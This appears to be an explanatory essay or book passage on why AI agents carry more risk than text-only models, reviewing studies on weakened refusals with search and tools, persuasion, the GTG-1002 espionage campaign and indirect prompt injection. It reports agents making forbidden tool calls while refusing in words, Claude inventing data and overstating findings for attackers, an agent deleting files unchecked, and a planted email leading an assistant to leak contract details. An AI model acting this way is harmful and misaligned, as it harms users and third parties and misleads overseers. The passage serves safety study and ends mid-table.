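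Removing names from the text before anyone can search it doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested anonymization on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents had already identified. Software that masks names and similar identifiers left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model. A system that found and rewrote revealing combinations of details cut this to between zero and seven, but it lost about a quarter of the information that made the interviews useful to researchers, because the details that identify a person are often the interesting ones.

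## Why acting differs from writing

Most dangerous text has no effect until a reader acts on it, and many readers can't or won't. An employer or stalker who gets a name from a model, for example, still has to decide what to do with it. An agent's output can take effect without a reader, because software carries it out.

### What stands between text and harm

When a text-only model explains how to do something dangerous, harm follows only if a person reads the explanation, believes it and acts on it. To act on it, that person needs the skill, the means (such as equipment, money or access to a building) and the will.

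Some text does harm as soon as someone reads it, such as a summary that invades a colleague's privacy by revealing his hospital appointment. But when the feared harm is a weapon or a theft, the reader still has to carry out most of the steps needed to build the weapon or commit the theft.

A model's correct answer may be useless to someone who has never held the equipment, so it is hard to judge from the answers alone how far they make up for missing skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models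 ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions for five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with a model. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

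After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People with a language model did tend to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

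Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

The trial isolated skill better than most studies do, because participants had a stocked laboratory and, as paid volunteers, a reason to try. But it didn't measure how much the more capable models of 2026 would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate even for its own time. It also didn't test agents. Every participant had to do the physical work, and the researchers say their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate it.

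### What changes when software carries out the output

Someone still has to start an agent, but it can then act without anyone reading, believing or even understanding its steps. Refusals are not a reliable substitute for a person checking each step, because models sometimes make tool calls for requests they would refuse in text, and agents have taken harmful steps that nobody requested.

An agent also has some of the access it would need to do harm. The mailbox assistant sends messages from the user's own address, so Priya has good reason to trust them. A text-only model could write the same email, but an outsider would need the user's password to send it from that address. Agents also tend to have wider permissions than their tasks require. The assistant needed four messages about Leeds but could have opened every message in the mailbox. A weak model that can change the payroll is more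 dangerous to a company's staff than a highly capable one that can only write text. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on what its accounts allow as well as on how capable its model is.

An agent's speed makes it harder for people to step in. An agent that sends one message a second will send 3,600 while its user is at lunch for an hour. A company can also run a thousand copies of an agent at once. Because the copies share the same weights, they may well all misread a confusing form in the same way, whereas a thousand clerks would misread it in different ways and some would ask a colleague.

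Nobody can take back a sent email, but many other actions are easier to undo, such as adding a calendar entry or changing a file that has a backup. Even so, a fast agent may do a lot before anyone notices a problem.

An agent receives the result of each tool call, so it can try something else when one fails. Users of a text-only model often try its advice themselves and paste the result back into the conversation, but each round takes effort, and many give up.

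### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Feedback matters most in long tasks, where errors build up. If a task needs ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). A small gain in the reliability of each step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, on harmful tasks as much as on useful ones.

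Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A step that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). An agent whose steps are already fairly reliable needs far fewer tries. The table shows what happens when it can notice a failed step and retry it once.

| Chance that one attempt at a step works | All ten steps work, one attempt each | All ten steps work, up to two attempts each |
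|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

A single retry does as much for the 90% agent as raising the reliability of each step to 99%.

These figures are too high if failures have a common cause. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of first attempts because half of its tasks are impossible for it and it has a 40% chance on each of the others. Ten tries then raise its success rate to about 50%, not 89%, because more attempts don't help with the impossible half. The agent also has to notice that it has failed before it can try again.

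The time an attempt takes and the consequences of failure also matter. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at every task, and very few of their novices finished. Growing cells takes days, and a participant who sent in DNA for checking waited up to 24 hours for the result. An agent working with software may get its result in under a second. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger concern for computer systems than for laboratories, unless software controls the laboratory. Failed attempts can also hinder an attacker, since a login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords and a burst of failures may alert the owner.

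### Coscientist: an early link to laboratory equipment

In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist in *Nature*. The system connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a program for running code and laboratory robots. When they asked it to carry out two well-known chemical reactions, it looked them up online, chose from the available chemicals, calculated the quantities and wrote the code that controlled a liquid-handling robot.

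The code contained an error in a command for one of the devices. The system consulted the manual, corrected the command and ran the procedure. Chemical analysis found the intended products. A person still had to move the sample plates, but the researchers reported that no human made any of the decisions.

Coscientist combined search, planning and action three years ago, and it overcame a failure in the way described above. Its users needed much less manual skill than the novices in the trial. But the reactions were standard, and specialists had chosen the equipment, stocked the chemicals and connected the devices. The experiment is good evidence that a model can direct equipment someone has already prepared, but weak evidence about what a novice could do, because setting up such a laboratory also takes skill and money.

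### GTG-1002: handing an attack to an agent

An attack on computers needs no such laboratory, because the agent's tools are programs that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

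People chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among several copies of the agent. They got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The agent then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, gained access and sorted stolen data by value. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

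Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's shorter account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example from the full report, the agent works for one to four hours and a person takes two to ten minutes to review and approve the result. At its peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second.

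An approval step protects others only if the person approving has some reason to say no. In this campaign, the people approving were the attackers, who wanted the harm. They used the step to check Claude's work, which they needed to do because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

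TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* reported that outside experts thought that Anthropic had probably inflated its claim and played down the human role, and that security professionals already knew that AI tools speed up attacks. The heise online article *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported doubts about the investigation.

The doubts about the percentage seem justified. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests to its own model. It couldn't see what the attackers did elsewhere, such as building and repairing their software, and its report includes no logs that an outsider could check. A company that sells both AI models and their use in cyber defence also has something to gain from a dramatic story, although this one embarrassed it too. But there is still little reason to doubt the more important claim,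 that attackers used the agent to carry out intrusions. Even at 50%, they would have handed over a great deal of skilled work.

The low success rate is only limited reassurance, because a few successes may be enough when software does most of the work of attacking 30 targets at once. An attacker who had to pay a team of specialists for each target couldn't afford to fail at most of them.

### The case for systems that only answer

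If action adds so much risk, developers could build systems that only give answers. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, put this idea to the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute, a research group that worried about AI far more intelligent than people, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve some goal. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action.

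Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. He argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to maximise anything through what it displays. He expected that even a very powerful AI could work this way and would be "far more safe" than an agent.

Part of this has held up well. The same language model can serve as a tool or as an agent, depending on whether the harness carries out its output, so a developer can keep the calculation and leave out the action. But the calculation now often includes actions of its own, such as web searches. Karnofsky's argument about trickery also fits language models less well than Google Maps, because post-training rewards the outputs that people prefer, and a summary that pleases its reader isn't always accurate.

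*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of someone asking an AI to prevent human suffering. One plan is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases. A tool is appealing because anyone who saw both plans would reject the first. But Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at the University of Oxford, pointed out that when a plan is less obviously terrible, a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

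Armstrong and his colleagues Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They used the term "oracle" for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A sufficiently capable oracle could still use its answers to influence the people who read them, for example by persuading them to give it more control. Someone could also misuse the answers of a well-behaved oracle. The researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

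### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern accepts that a tool may be safer than an agent but argues that people won't stick with tools. Much of the argument is about what users want. For example, a driver who asks for directions would rather get to the destination without driving.

People also slow a system down. If a person takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, the person becomes the bottleneck, and the gain from removing them grows. People who remain in the process may lose the skill to check the machine's work and end up approving whatever it proposes.

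Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to read next, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that has to accept whatever data it receives. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by answering and taking no other action. So the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

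*Tools want to become agents* suggests, more speculatively, that if someone asks an AI tool for the most effective plan within their resources, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

Gwern's economic argument has held up well. The McKinsey survey found that large companies are using agents more, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers build agents because their users want them.

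The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models acquired much of their general ability in pre-training, during which they don't choose what to read or take actions. But Bengio and colleagues say recent progress has come increasingly from post-training, and rewarding a model for completing tasks is closer to what Gwern had in mind. The argument that an agent can do whatever a tool can is only about performance. An agent that could limit itself to answering may not do so, and a developer who cares about the worst outcome may reasonably accept a less capable system.

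### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues revived the case for systems that don't act in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions. Both would estimate the uncertainty in their results.

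Bengio and his colleagues want to prevent the model from forming goals, as well as leave out the tools. One method is to fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. A system rewarded for how people respond to its answers could learn to steer those people. Another method is to limit the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer. The system would then gain nothing from an answer that changes the outcome.

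The proposal responds to the worry about oracles, but it is still a design, and nobody has shown that a system built this way would match the abilities of today's agents. Bengio and his colleagues intend the system to speed up science, help with research on safer AI and act as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose. The guardrail is the most practical answer to Gwern because it doesn't require companies to give up agents. However, it makes the non-agentic system part of a larger one that acts, so its mistakes have the same consequences as any other mistake in an agent.

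### How text acts through people

Most of the debate about oracles took place without evidence of how well a machine can persuade, but that evidence now exists for short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed a political issue or a charity by text with either an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

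In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI systems wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

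So speed is an advantage for text as well as for action, and a human reader provides less protection than the tool argument implies. A harmful text depends on several things from its reader, and belief is probably the easiest of them for a model to produce. But the experiments involved paid volunteers, ordinary political opinions and small sums for a good cause. Persuading someone to give 21 pence to a children's charity is very different from persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard, and persuasion can't supply equipment or practical skill that the reader lacks.

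The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average shift in opinion from talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any shift from talking to a human. Fading somewhat limits the harm when it depends on a lasting change of mind, as in an election months away, but helps less when one decision is enough. Participants in the charity experiment were no more inclined to donate when the researchers asked again about four and a half months later, but they had already given the money.

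## Harmful requests from users: how search and tools weaken refusals

Someone who wants an agent's help with something harmful first has to get past the model's refusals. Developers train refusals mostly on written answers, and most safety tests also cover only text. For example, HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, measures how often a model replies with harmful text.

An agent's context contains retrieved pages and tool descriptions as well as the user's request, and its output may be a tool call instead of an answer. To test whether these differences weaken refusals, researchers give a model the same harmful request, or a close variant, with and without search or tools.

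AgentHarm, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of agents. Its evaluation set pairs 176 harmful tasks in 11 categories with 176 similar harmless ones. Cartagena and Teixeira note in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that AgentHarm found models "surprisingly compliant" with the harmful tasks. But AgentHarm reported refusals and completed harm separately, so its results don't show how often both happened in the same run. For example, if a model refuses in half of its runs and completes the task in half, these may be the same runs or different ones.

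### Fewer refusals with search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five fairly small models with and without access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 84% on average without search, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with the web. On another set, refusals fell from 97% to about 80% with either source.

A single retrieved document caused most of the drop. Agents that searched in four rounds and fetched up to ten documents each time did only slightly worse, and better search queries made little difference. On 250 harmless prompts, search had no clear effect on the safety of the answers.

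Yu and colleagues also told some agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. This brought the average refusal rate on the first set back up to 70–75%, still well below 84%.

The paper's summary adds that agents with search often behaved less safely than models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. This was true mainly for questions about stereotypes. On harmful requests, the models without refusals were usually less safe than the agents.

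These agents also had different instructions from the plain models and wrote their own queries, so the results don't show whether the retrieved text or something else about the agents weakened the refusals.

### The page and the act of fetching it

To separate these causes, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used pages chosen in advance. The study paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics and tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

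| Condition | What happens | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The model receives only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Pasted page | The prompt contains the page's text and the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The prompt contains the page's address and the request, and the model fetches the page | 2.66 |
| Separated fetching | The model fetches the page first and receives the harmful request in a later message | 2.44 |

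Most of the increase came from the page itself. Pasting it into the prompt raised the mean score by 0.67, and having the model fetch it added another 0.19. The share of answers that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% without retrieval to 47.1% for the agent.

The extra 0.19 isn't very consistent, because the agent scored higher than the pasted page in only five of the eight models. The difference from separated fetching, where the model fetches the same page with the same tool before it receives the harmful request, is more consistent. The mean score with separated fetching was 0.22 lower than the agent's, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Nawal and colleagues attribute this difference to a commitment bias, meaning that once a model has responded to a harmful request with a tool call, it is less likely to refuse in the same turn.

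Further experiments tested a simpler explanation, that a second message just gives the model another chance to refuse. Adding an unrelated harmless exchange before the request produced only about a third of the improvement. Keeping both messages but putting the fetch back with the harmful request raised the scores again.

Separated fetching, which Nawal and colleagues call DEFER, removes only about a quarter of the total increase (0.22 of 0.86). It is also less suited to agents that have to find their own sources, because they need the request to write a query. An assistant that receives a link can open it before the model processes the rest of the message.

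### Pages that warn against the act

Nawal and colleagues graded each page from 1, if it opposed the harmful act, to 5, if it helped with it. The pages that helped most led to the most harmful answers, with a mean harmfulness score of 2.91. Even pages that warned against the act raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25.

The 25% increase that the paper reports is in the average score, not in the share of requests that the models complied with. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, so the increase of 0.45 points is easier to judge. Scores rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

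In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat without a page to read, but wrote a detailed one after fetching emergency instructions for fire wardens, which covered only evacuation and reporting. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the topic activates related knowledge the model already has. As evidence, they found that harmful details in the answers were often not on the page, and that masking the topic's keywords restored refusals.

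Pages on unrelated subjects gave a mean of 1.72, slightly below the figure without retrieval. This also fits the explanation, but the prompt asks for an answer based on the page, so an unrelated page gives the model an easy reason not to answer. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much the topic matters.

If the explanation is right, retrieval can weaken refusals even when the page contains nothing dangerous, because the dangerous knowledge comes from the model's training. A model trained on filtered text would have less of this knowledge. Summarising the page first doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced full pages with summaries, the agent's mean was still 0.58 higher than without retrieval, probably because a summary is shorter but still on the same topic.

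The effects were much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the mean by only 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, which all refused most of these requests outright, but by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. Separated fetching made DeepSeek-V3's answers more harmful. The size of the problem in small open models therefore doesn't reliably predict its size in other models.

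### Harmful searches

A search query sends information out, so it can do harm before any page comes back. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents produced harmful answers more often than the same models without search, especially after training that rewarded answers only for being useful. Harmful answers were more common when the agents' queries were unsafe.

A model may write harmful search queries even after refusing a request. In one test in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), the researchers began the model's response with a refusal, followed by the marker that opens a search. Models trained to search still wrote harmful queries. The test doesn't show how often a model would start such a search by itself after refusing. According to the paper, refusals and harmful searches can occur together because they come from different stages of training.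 The model learned to refuse during instruction tuning and to search during reinforcement learning.

Models differ in how readily they search when a request is harmful. When Nawal and colleagues let models choose whether to search, ten of eleven searched for at least 5% of the harmful requests, and six did so for at least 26.7%. A model that refuses before searching retrieves no pages that could weaken its refusal.

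### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira set out to measure the overlap that AgentHarm did not report. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as agents in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The tools were simulated and returned made-up data. Some requests were plain, and others used known jailbreak techniques.

In some of the study's runs, the model refused the request in its final text after it had already made a forbidden tool call. Even when the agent's instructions told it to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs, or roughly 5%.

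The share is higher among the runs where the model refused in words, and it depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. With safety instructions, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with placeholders in its text but put the real values in the tool call.

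Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. The test scores the text only after all the tool calls have finished, so a model that opens a file, finds private data and then refuses to pass it on counts as having both refused and acted. The refusal still does some good if the tool only reads data, but it comes too late if the tool has already sent a message or deleted a record.

Claude also did much better on a simpler measure, avoiding forbidden calls in 80% of runs with neutral instructions, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But it made no tool call in 74% of runs, and in runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones just 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. Yet making no call is the right response to a harmful request, so the lead still matters if Claude uses its tools normally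 for legitimate work.

### Conditioned divergence

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs instead. They wrote 2,304 prompts in sets of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set presents the same request in plain chat, to an agent with tools, and to that agent with extra pressure to comply. Half the sets are harmful and half are harmless. Fixed rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval.

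Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call when the model has tools:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call / all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. This measure excludes the other 95 requests because the model didn't refuse them in chat, so there was no refusal to carry over to tool use.

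The table gives the results for ordinary tool prompts. The last column is a calculation from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
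| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusal in chat gives some indication of what it will do with tools. Every model made unsafe calls less often for requests it had refused in chat. Llama was roughly half as likely to make an unsafe call for these requests, but for Qwen the difference was small.

A model can have a low divergence without choosing its actions well. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, so an agent built on it might be safer partly because it uses tools less often.

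Extra pressure raised Qwen's divergence to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, but didn't raise it in the other three models. Instructions that stressed safety lowered divergence in every model, though unevenly. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut Gemma's from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%.

Some of the gap in these figures may come from the wording of the prompts, since the chat prompts don't mention tools and the agent prompts ask for particular ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it can also be hard to tell a refusal from an inability to act. A chat model that answers "I can't transfer money" may simply have no tool for the transfer. If the researchers counted such answers as refusals, the measured gap would be too large.

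### The internal refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also examined what happens inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, then subtracted one average from the other to get what is known as the refusal direction. The refusal signal is a single score that measures how far the numbers for a new prompt point in this direction. Earlier research had found that removing the direction makes chat models stop refusing.

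In four of the five models, all except Llama, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. If we randomly picked one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reran the tool prompts with the signal reset to its value in chat. If the weak signal were the only cause, this should have prevented nearly all the unsafe calls. It prevented 13–34% of them in four models and 90% in Gemma, which had made only about 40 in this test.

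Most of the improvement came from models making no call, and 80–96% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

A single score may also miss much of what produces a refusal, because other layers or directions could contribute. In some models, it isn't clear that the score measures refusal. Removing the direction from Qwen raised its refusals of harmful chat prompts from 78% to 94%, when it should have lowered them. Qwen also had the widest gap between chat and tools, which is still mostly unexplained.

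Increasing the signal further makes an agent safer but less useful. At the highest setting that kept its output mostly coherent, Qwen made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful requests, down from 54%, but it also used tools on fewer harmless requests, 48% instead of 66%.

### Which part of an agent's context matters

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, avoided changes in wording by keeping each request the same. The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58% to 3% when the model had the full context of an agent.

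They then added the parts of that context one at a time. At each step, they used a refusal direction taken from chat to measure how well the model's internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama scored 0.927 in chat, 0.933 after they added a description of the agent's role, and 0.891 after they added instructions for using tools. Adding the tool specifications lowered the score to 0.740. The tool specifications also caused the largest drop in two other models. A chat prompt padded to about the same length still scored 0.916, so length wasn't the reason.

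A tool specification is a nested, code-like description of a tool's name, purpose and inputs. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the specifications as plain text, Llama's score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the score reached only 0.776. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest this may be because training teaches models to associate the format with taking action, but they didn't test this.

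One tested remedy, SafeKeep, gives the same model the request and a plain-text description of the tools before the agent starts, and asks it to judge whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the usual format reached only 45.0%, which supports the claim that the format affects behaviour as well as the internal score.

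The published accuracy figures imply that SafeKeep also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the four models handled correctly, from about 98% to about 89%.

These findings are consistent with those of Gupta and colleagues, but they leave the explanation incomplete. The format of the tool specifications may explain why the refusal signal weakens, but many unsafe calls remained after the signal was restored. The larger Llama model in *Behavior Beyond Text* showed no clear weakening on average, so the mechanism may also differ between models of the same family.

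### Recognising a risk and acting on it

A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't know that an action is dangerous. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. The user hadn't asked for harm, but a refusal also depends on recognising a risk and acting on it.

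The researchers tested the models in three ways on each case. The models answered yes over 98% of the time when the researchers described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. When shown the full record of the agent's steps, they identified the risk in 78% of cases on average. When put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 13% of cases on average, and the best model did so in 26%.

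The study's design partly explains the size of this gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered yes would get full marks for knowledge. The researchers had also picked cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so a low score for safe action was likely. The gap between knowing and acting is probably real, but the figures don't measure how often agents take risks in ordinary use.

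The models' response to safety reminders is better evidence that they had usable knowledge. Safety instructions alone raised the share of safe actions from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9% to 54% for GPT-4o. A further system, in which the same model separately reviewed each proposed action, raised these shares to 80% and 72%. The models could often apply their knowledge when something in the context made safety part of the task.

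Cartagena and Teixeira describe a similar failure in a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a prompt as a jailbreak attempt and reasoned that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The software blocked the requests in this run, but in the runs without blocking, the simulated tools returned whatever the model requested.

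An automatic keyword search, which the researchers call exploratory, found this kind of reasoning in 87% of Claude's unsafe runs. The exact figure is doubtful, but the example shows a danger of building agents with several layers of protection. A model may treat the next layer as a reason not to refuse, even if that layer doesn't exist.

### Newer commercial models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of October 2026. The tools were often simulated, and a simulated bank transfer leaves out the passwords, limits and second approvals that might stop a real one. Automated judges or fixed rules scored most of the results, and human checks generally agreed well with the judges.

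The gap extends beyond the smallest models. Without added safeguards, GPT-5.4 mini refused only 38.6% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks in tests by Pan and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40.3%. Both refused many more than the small Llama model, which refused 5.0%, but they still attempted or mishandled most of the tasks.

Developers' own tests suggest that training can improve refusals in agents. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the model refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses legitimate requests more often. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions on its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, as the independent studies found for agents.

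Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself. A higher refusal rate in an agent also doesn't show whether the model still refuses less often with tools than in chat. To find out, researchers would have to give the newer models the same requests in chat and with working tools.

Even if a model refused as reliably with tools as in chat, it could refuse only requests it recognised as harmful. The GTG-1002 attackers disguised their requests as legitimate work, so such a model might have accepted them in both settings.

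## Planted instructions from third parties

The GTG-1002 attackers gave Claude Code its instructions directly, as its users. Someone with no access to an agent can also direct it by putting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read.

### How data turns into instructions

Most software keeps commands separate from data. A mail program can display a message about deleting files without deleting any, because it takes commands only from buttons and menus. A language model has no such separation. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the system joins everything it has collected into one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight to give it.

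Developers label the parts of the context and train models to give retrieved text less authority than the user. But the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and a model trained to take them into account can still fail to do so. Developers also can't train models to ignore all instructions in retrieved text. A user who asks an assistant to register her for a conference wants it to follow the instructions on the registration page. The model has to judge which instructions she would want it to follow, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

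Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but they cannot do the same with a language model.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had at first assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion software and on test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker could publish the instructions on a web page, email them or hide them in an image. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and it followed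 instructions there that were invisible to the user.

Planted instructions could lead to data theft, fraud, false summaries and a worm that spreads when an assistant reads a planted email and sends copies to other people. An attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps, so a more capable model is more useful to the attacker as well as to its user. This evidence comes from individual demonstrations, which show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

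Planted instructions can cause harm even when the user's request is innocent. Ordinary retrieved pages can weaken a model's refusals, but nobody wrote them for that purpose, and the effect matters mainly when the user asks for something harmful.

### The mailbox assistant under attack

Suppose a stranger emails the mailbox assistant's user in the week before her trip, and she never opens the message. Its subject line mentions the Leeds meeting. The body has a few polite sentences, followed by instructions to find her recent correspondence about a confidential contract and send the main points to an outside address.

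On Friday she makes the same request. This time the mailbox search returns ten messages instead of nine, and the model opens the stranger's message along with the others because its subject fits. The context now contains both her instructions and the stranger's. If the model follows both, it searches the mailbox again, reads the messages about the contract, and emails a summary to the stranger. Then it finds the train, writes to Priya and gives the user its usual closing reply.

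| Capability | What it contributes to the theft |
|---|---|
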